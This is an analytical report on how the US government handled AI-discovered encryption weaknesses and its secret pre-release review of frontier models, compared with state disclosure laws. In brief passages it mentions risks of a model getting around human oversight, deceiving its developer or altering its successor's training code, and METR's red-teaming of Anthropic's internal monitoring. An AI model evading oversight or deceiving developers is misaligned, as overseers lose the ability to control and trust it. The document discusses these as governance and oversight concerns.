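The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. The test adds the number of years information must stay secret to the number of years needed to replace the encryption. If the total exceeds the number of years before someone can break the old system, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, changing its encryption takes four years, and attackers need ten years to break the old kind. The last records sent under the old encryption would be readable from year 10, but should stay private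 until year 24.

Learning earlier of a threat to encryption helps even when an organisation already has enough time to replace its encryption before the attack arrives. Most other defences gain nothing from warning beyond the time they need to prepare. Each month sooner that the organisation replaces its encryption protects another month of messages from an adversary who is storing them to decrypt later, even if the attack is still ten years away. Digital signatures raise less of this problem, because a forger gains little from forging a signature on software that everyone has since replaced. That may be why Trump's June order sets an earlier deadline for key exchange than for signatures.

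### Months of notice and years of work

Matishak and Martin report that the order gives agencies until 2030 to change key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to change signatures there, and until 2035 to finish everything. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. The two accounts may be describing different groups of systems, but either way the work takes years. Google had already set a target of 2029, and Reuters reports that Google and Mozilla sped up their plans after the December warning.

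Because replacing encryption can take years, a few months' extra notice may leave most of an organisation's period of exposure in place. Suppose that hostile actors can use a similar method nine months after the government first hears of it, and that the government waits five months before warning everyone else. An organisation that needs three years to change its encryption would be exposed for 32 months, or 27 if the government had warned it immediately. One that needs seven months, roughly the time Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed themselves, would be exposed for three months instead of none. The fastest organisations therefore gain the most from an early warning, in that it can prevent their exposure entirely.

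The calculation also shows that a government's lead time differs from a defender's. Anthropic and OpenAI could start planning when they made their discoveries, but a water company or a regional bank could start on 2 December at the earliest. In *'This isn't over'*, Nolan (2026) reports Prince's explanation that his company tends to hear about security flaws early because it carries such a large share of internet traffic. Early briefings for a few large companies can protect many of their customers, but they don't help an organisation that runs its own old equipment.

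Some of the work could have begun without any secret discovery, because quantum computers had for decades given organisations a reason to change their encryption, and NIST's standards were two years old. The companies' reports mainly gave officials reason to act faster. A rule the NSA set before the warning requires new equipment for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A contractor who bought equipment without them in November, a few weeks after the NSA had reason to worry, may have to replace it. The agency warned that such purchases could create lasting weaknesses and lead to costly hardware replacement.

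### The requested pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters adds that Google paused as well. In a joint statement two days after the Times report, the companies mention neither a pause nor a request for one. They defend testing models for cryptographic skill, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and announce new safeguards to stop both public and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption.

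Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the NSA is considering further restrictions. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial users might find it harder to search for weaknesses with AI, and the NSA might get a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export of strong encryption. Under the proposal, the United States might also classify foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to see it.

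Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it, and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

### Theft or rediscovery

Officials had a reason to want less research as well as more secrecy. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. A thief could gain more as the companies' results become more detailed. A pause limits what there is to steal while the companies improve their security.

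Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, makes the opposing case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and accepts delay in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. She argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, and that encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on this. The companies cited her in their statement.

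She and the officials worry about different ways a rival could get the same result. If Chinese researchers would need years to find it themselves, theft is the main danger and a pause makes sense. If they would find it within months, a pause protects very little and uses up time in which American companies could have learned more. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind, which would mean Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Using Epoch AI's average of seven months, the share is less than a third. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, though both had models probably stronger than any in China.

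Which research the companies pause matters at least as much as how long they pause it. Defenders have already decided to abandon the old encryption, so learning that it is even weaker would change their plans only if it changed the deadline. Learning of a weakness in ML-KEM or ML-DSA would be far more valuable, because governments and companies are about to spend years installing them. A pause that stopped attacks on the old systems but let researchers attack the new ones would meet much of Goldwasser's objection. Anthropic published its lattice results during its reported pause, but nobody has made the terms of the pause public. According to one of Reuters' sources, leading American companies are at a virtual standstill.

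### HAWK and the case for publishing

Four months before the December warning, Anthropic had publicly disclosed another weakness. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack. It effectively halved HAWK's key strength in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so the attack cut that work by far more than half. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

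Publication worked well for HAWK because nobody was using it, so an attacker who read the paper had nothing to attack. The designers also needed the details to judge whether the attack was real. A private report to the NSA could have been worse, because other experts might have kept reviewing a system that was already broken, or NIST might even have adopted it.

Publishing a method for breaking encryption in daily use gives attackers a head start over every organisation that needs years to replace that encryption. The 90 days that software companies usually get to repair a flaw would be far too short. In this case it was better to report the weakness privately and then warn the public without revealing the method. Keeping the method secret would be harder to justify in, say, 2036, when most systems should have changed and the remaining users would be those who had ignored the warning.

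In November, Anthropic took a middle course with its lattice results, sharing them first with the government and outside cryptographers, then publishing them on the same day as the panel's assessment. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) praises the panel but describes how announcing its existence fed rumours that something terrible had happened. The review group's members could judge the danger because they had seen the mathematics.

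The secret findings have had no such public review. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about them have promised secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. Vagueness also did harm. Nolan reports that bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell by as much as 14% on 3 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements two days later as a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will change their encryption without enough testing and knock important services offline, a more lasting harm than market losses.

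The guidance may have given a capable attacker much of what the government was trying to hide. A foreign mathematician who accepts Valsorda's inference knows that a weakness exists and where to look for it. If the government had named the affected systems but withheld the method, such a person would have learned little more, and thousands of defenders would have known which systems to replace first. The government may have had a good reason not to name them, such as a risk that the names would reveal the method to an expert, but it hasn't given one.

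### Could the NSA keep a flaw for its own use?

The NSA can exploit a new weakness against foreign governments or tell everyone to stop using the affected system, the same conflict it faced in the 1970s. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies reported them. If it did, and kept quiet to use them, organisations lost years in which they could have changed their encryption without a rush. There is no public evidence either way. The NSA is reputedly the largest American employer of mathematicians, and the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed little about its success in breaking codes.

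The government does have a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the rules that the White House published in 2017, it works roughly like this:

1. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. Other agencies declare whether they have an interest in the flaw, either in using it or in getting it fixed.
3. A board of intelligence, defence and civilian departments decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it.
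4. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The 2017 rules were written for products that a supplier can repair. They also let agreements with outside partners limit what the government discloses, which could matter when the government learns of a flaw from a company.

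Heartbleed, a flaw in a popular encryption library, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. When it became public in April 2014, Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who claimed that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

In 2026 the NSA warned people and recommended standards that the companies consider unaffected. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, has described a test that helps explain why. Under this "nobody but us" test, the agency can justify keeping a flaw secret if only the United States can exploit it. A weakness that two companies find separately within months of each other is unlikely to pass. The warning doesn't show what the agency would do with a flaw that only one company had found, using a model that no rival could match for a year.

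Partial secrecy could also serve both of the NSA's missions. American organisations that trust the agency will change their encryption, while some foreign ones will be slower, and the NSA could keep reading their messages in the meantime. Nothing in the public record shows that it is doing this. But the possibility gives foreign governments and companies a reason to distrust its advice, and Soghoian notes that many cryptographers already regard the agency as a malicious actor. These governments and companies have more reason to trust NIST, which sets the civilian standards, but it published only a brief statement on 3 December. The statement promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards without naming any algorithms.

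The companies are now a check on the NSA, because it can't keep a flaw secret when Anthropic or OpenAI also knows about it and wants customers to be safe. The companies also reported to CAISI, according to VandeHei. Mandatory clearances would weaken that check, because researchers with clearances can go to prison for revealing classified findings. Giving the NSA the right to see findings first would weaken it further, unless CAISI and CISA, which don't intercept foreign messages, received them at the same time.

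## Classified testing in Washington and public disclosure laws in the states

The government has reason to withhold the encryption findings of 2026, because attackers could use them. It has also withheld its rules for reviewing unreleased models, though these would be of little use to attackers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI companies to publish how they manage dangerous capabilities. Officials in Washington know more about frontier models than they did two years ago. But if they gained that knowledge by handling the subject in secret, the public may know less than it would have under ordinary regulation.

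Political scientists call this kind of move securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and asks for measures outside the normal rules of politics. If the audience accepts this, officials can act faster and explain less. The theory applies to real dangers as well as imaginary ones, because it concerns how people present them. Wæver thought that problems were usually better handled through ordinary politics.

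Frontier AI fits the theory only in part. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary scheme and rules out compulsory licensing, so the government has formally claimed no emergency powers. But Congress passed no law establishing the scheme, and the public can't read it.

### What Washington keeps secret

The order classifies its cyber benchmark and the threshold for counting as a covered frontier model. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model scored. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse to have it labeled a covered frontier model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint about a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

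The order does not classify the framework that participating companies are supposed to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline. On 4 August the White House showed the final version to a larger group but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies relied largely on memory, Axios reported in September. Outsiders could not tell who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had no duty to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

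Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which includes the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The government pointed to a May draft of the executive order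 for the framework's legal authority, but withheld that draft too.

The other 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before officials finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes, so it seems that companies submitted the lists and officials approved names from them. This supports the description of OpenAI's first partners as "government-approved". OpenAI's own announcement had left unclear whether they were.

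### The NSA as tester, judge and customer

On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it. He doesn't name the models, which may include Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles in June were already public. If there are others, the government has been privately doing something close to what the order says it does not authorise. A company that needs government contracts and export permission may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

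Outsiders can't judge these decisions without a list of them. Suppose the NSA delayed five models and two were dangerous. The public would want to know that it had caught those two, and the companies would want to know why it had delayed the other three. False alarms made French and Dutch commanders stop believing warnings in 1940. An agency that keeps its false alarms secret may avoid that loss of trust for a while, but it also loses outside criticism that could help it make fewer mistakes.

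The NSA also wants the models for its own work. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has used Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A national security directive issued in June required defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Holding a model back for a month could therefore protect hospitals, give the agency's hackers a head start, or both, and outsiders cannot tell which.

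CAISI has a record of testing unreleased models, so VandeHei undervalues it when he calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models. But CAISI has also become less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause either ended within weeks or did not cover foreign models.

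In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the staff's independence. By then the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes two remedies:

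1. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
2. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

The research centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. They do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies. Their findings would presumably be classified too, so the first remedy might make the NSA's decisions more accurate without telling the public anything. The second remedy would do more for openness, because it would let a rural water company see whether it qualified for early access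 and make it harder for officials to choose partners as a favour.

### What state law makes public

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what protections it applies and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

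Other information goes only to officials. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state exempts these summaries and incident reports from its public-records law.

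Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can at least see how often a company cites national security.

| Information | California's SB 53 | Federal scheme |
|---|---|---|
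| The rules | Public law; published company frameworks | Unpublished framework; classified threshold |
| Risk assessments of a new model | Published summary at release | Officials, and the developer "as appropriate" |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Officials, if the developer offers the model |
| Serious incidents | Confidential reports; anonymised public totals from 2027 | No process for public reports |
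| Partners with early access | Not covered | Names and criteria withheld |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It also requires companies to publish frameworks that cover internal use and to submit confidential quarterly summaries of internal risks, and it allows redactions on similar grounds. Companies will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Starting in 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could check whether a company follows its published framework, which the public can't tell from reading it.

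These laws are weaker than the table may suggest. Companies write their own frameworks and run their own tests, and the public learns almost nothing about a model that stays inside the company. Incident reporting also has a large gap. California's definition of an incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic loss, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face break-in was serious by most people's standards but doesn't clearly fit any of these.

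### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order directed agencies to challenge state laws they considered onerous and to attach conditions to some federal funds, according to Particle.news' *White House Defends AI Plan at Hill Hearing, Withholds National Framework Details*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

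An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needed Congress or the courts. On 20 March 2026 it sent Congress a list of legislative priorities that included pre-emption, a federal law that overrides the states' own. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the list as short on details. Congress had not passed pre-emption by June, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Illinois passed its law anyway, and in November New York was preparing to enforce its own.

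There are fair arguments for one national law. A company with customers in every state would prefer to write one set of reports, and national security is a federal responsibility. But if Congress overrode the state laws and left only the present federal scheme, companies would no longer have to publish their frameworks, and the public would get nothing in return. A federal law could avoid this by including publication duties at least as strong as California's.

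### The dispute over secrecy

Critics of the federal scheme compare it with other safety regulation. Semafor points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests for cars. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* makes a similar comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison with medicines and cars is a good argument for publishing the rules but a weaker one for publishing the test questions. A car maker that knows how the crash test works may build a safer car, but an AI developer that knows a benchmark's questions can train its model on them without making it any safer.

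A second complaint is that treating AI as a security problem narrows what officials look for. The benchmark covers only hacking, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that the framework, judging by leaks, omits many core safety concerns. People in hospitals, schools or labour unions who know about a neglected danger can't point out the omission because they haven't seen the document.

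Secrecy can also protect officials and companies from awkward questions. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and has not earned blind trust. Allen speaks for the organisation suing the government, but the dispute with Anthropic supports the argument somewhat. More than two dozen groups from the left and right, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, signed a letter asking for the framework's release. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful companies while leaving makers of open models uninformed, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

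The most practical objection is that secrecy could leave the government less well informed. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Officials might then overlook a small laboratory with an unexpectedly strong model.

Defenders of secrecy also have good arguments. Attackers could use some findings, such as a working exploit for software that most users have not yet patched. If a threshold were published, thieves would know which models were worth stealing. The names of partners could also be sensitive, because an attacker would learn from them which power companies had tested their systems with the latest model and which had not. None of these arguments justifies withholding the framework's general rules or the criteria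 for choosing partners.

Presenting AI as a security problem also led to federal review. The administration had abolished Biden's reporting duty and dismissed much AI regulation as a burden, but 16 months later it set up a new review scheme because of a model's hacking ability. A more open scheme may never have been possible, in which case the alternative was no federal review. Britain's institute kept testing and publishing after it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, so a focus on security doesn't have to end publication.

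States passed public disclosure laws even as Washington became more secretive. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed a disclosure law in December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the month after the federal order. This doesn't prove that federal secrecy and state disclosure are compatible in the long run, since the states may have acted partly because Washington would not.

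Semafor suggests a less sinister reason for the secrecy, which is that officials may not have much of a process to hide yet. The framework is consistent with that, since it is seven pages long and its central definition is vague. But outside criticism is most useful at this stage, before companies and agencies get used to the scheme's mistakes.

### Details for officials, summaries for the public

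Tiered disclosure is a possible compromise. The public gets a summary, regulators and trusted evaluators get more detail, and only people with security clearances see the most dangerous findings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme for models that companies use themselves. It covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's main systems, even if customers can use the same model. This makes sense because a model sold to the public may be more dangerous inside the company, where it can alter the code that trains its successor.

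Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what companies should disclose about such models. Charnock and colleagues propose questions on capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and would start with these four:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
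3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Answering the second question would do the most to prevent surprise. A company with a model like Mythos Preview could tell the public that its internal model was far better than its released one at writing exploits. It could give regulators the scores and let cleared officials see the exploits. A hospital's IT manager would then know to patch systems faster, while an attacker would learn only that such a model was possible.

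Even a summary has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. A company that has to publish its failings may also look for them less carefully. For sensitive items, they suggest delayed publication or confidential reports to regulators, which would reduce the first problem more than the second.

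They want a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The first condition matters because companies can release models soon after finishing them. If a company releases each model 60 days after completing it and reports only every 90 days, about one model in three will reach the public before appearing in a report. But companies would decide for themselves which changes are significant, and could be slow to recognize those they would rather not report.

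A report is also hard to check from outside. The best solution so far is to give independent testers access to a company's models and systems. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first such comparison across companies. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Illinois's audits could make outside checks routine if auditors get similar access.

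The same tiers would suit the federal scheme. The government could publish the framework, the criteria for partners and a yearly count of the models it had reviewed, delayed or rejected. Congressional committees with the right clearances could see the reasons for each decision, and only testers would need to see the benchmark's questions. A foreign spy service would learn very little of use from this arrangement.

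Tiers work only if someone other than the holder of the information can challenge which tier it is placed in. Charnock and colleagues would let companies choose the tier until the risks are clearer, and the White House has put nearly everything in the top tier. California's requirement that companies justify their redactions is a modest check, and a judge could provide a stronger one in Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

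### How displacement would show

Security review has displaced public knowledge only if the public knows less than it would have without the review, and official secrecy alone doesn't show that. The best evidence so far comes from CAISI. In late 2024 its predecessor and the British institute published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If the centre keeps testing American models but publishes results only for Chinese ones, the public will have lost information it used to get. The reported pause in June suggests this may be happening, though CAISI may also have had commercial or political reasons to say less about American companies.

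There is less sign that the federal review is displacing what companies publish. Anthropic still issued a system card for Mythos 5.2 in November and reported on the British tests, and state law now requires companies to disclose much of what they once disclosed by choice. That could change if companies began to cite the federal review as a reason to leave findings out. Researchers could track this by counting the SB 53 redactions for which companies cite national security.

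Comparing what companies publish about hacking and biology would help separate the effect of the federal scheme from ordinary commercial secrecy. The order covers hacking but not biology, while competition gives companies reasons to withhold results in both. If companies published less about hacking after June 2026 but not less about biology, the scheme would be a likely cause. If publication fell at the same rate in both, competition would be a better explanation. The comparison would have to allow for the greater danger of some new hacking findings, which a responsible company might withhold without any government request.
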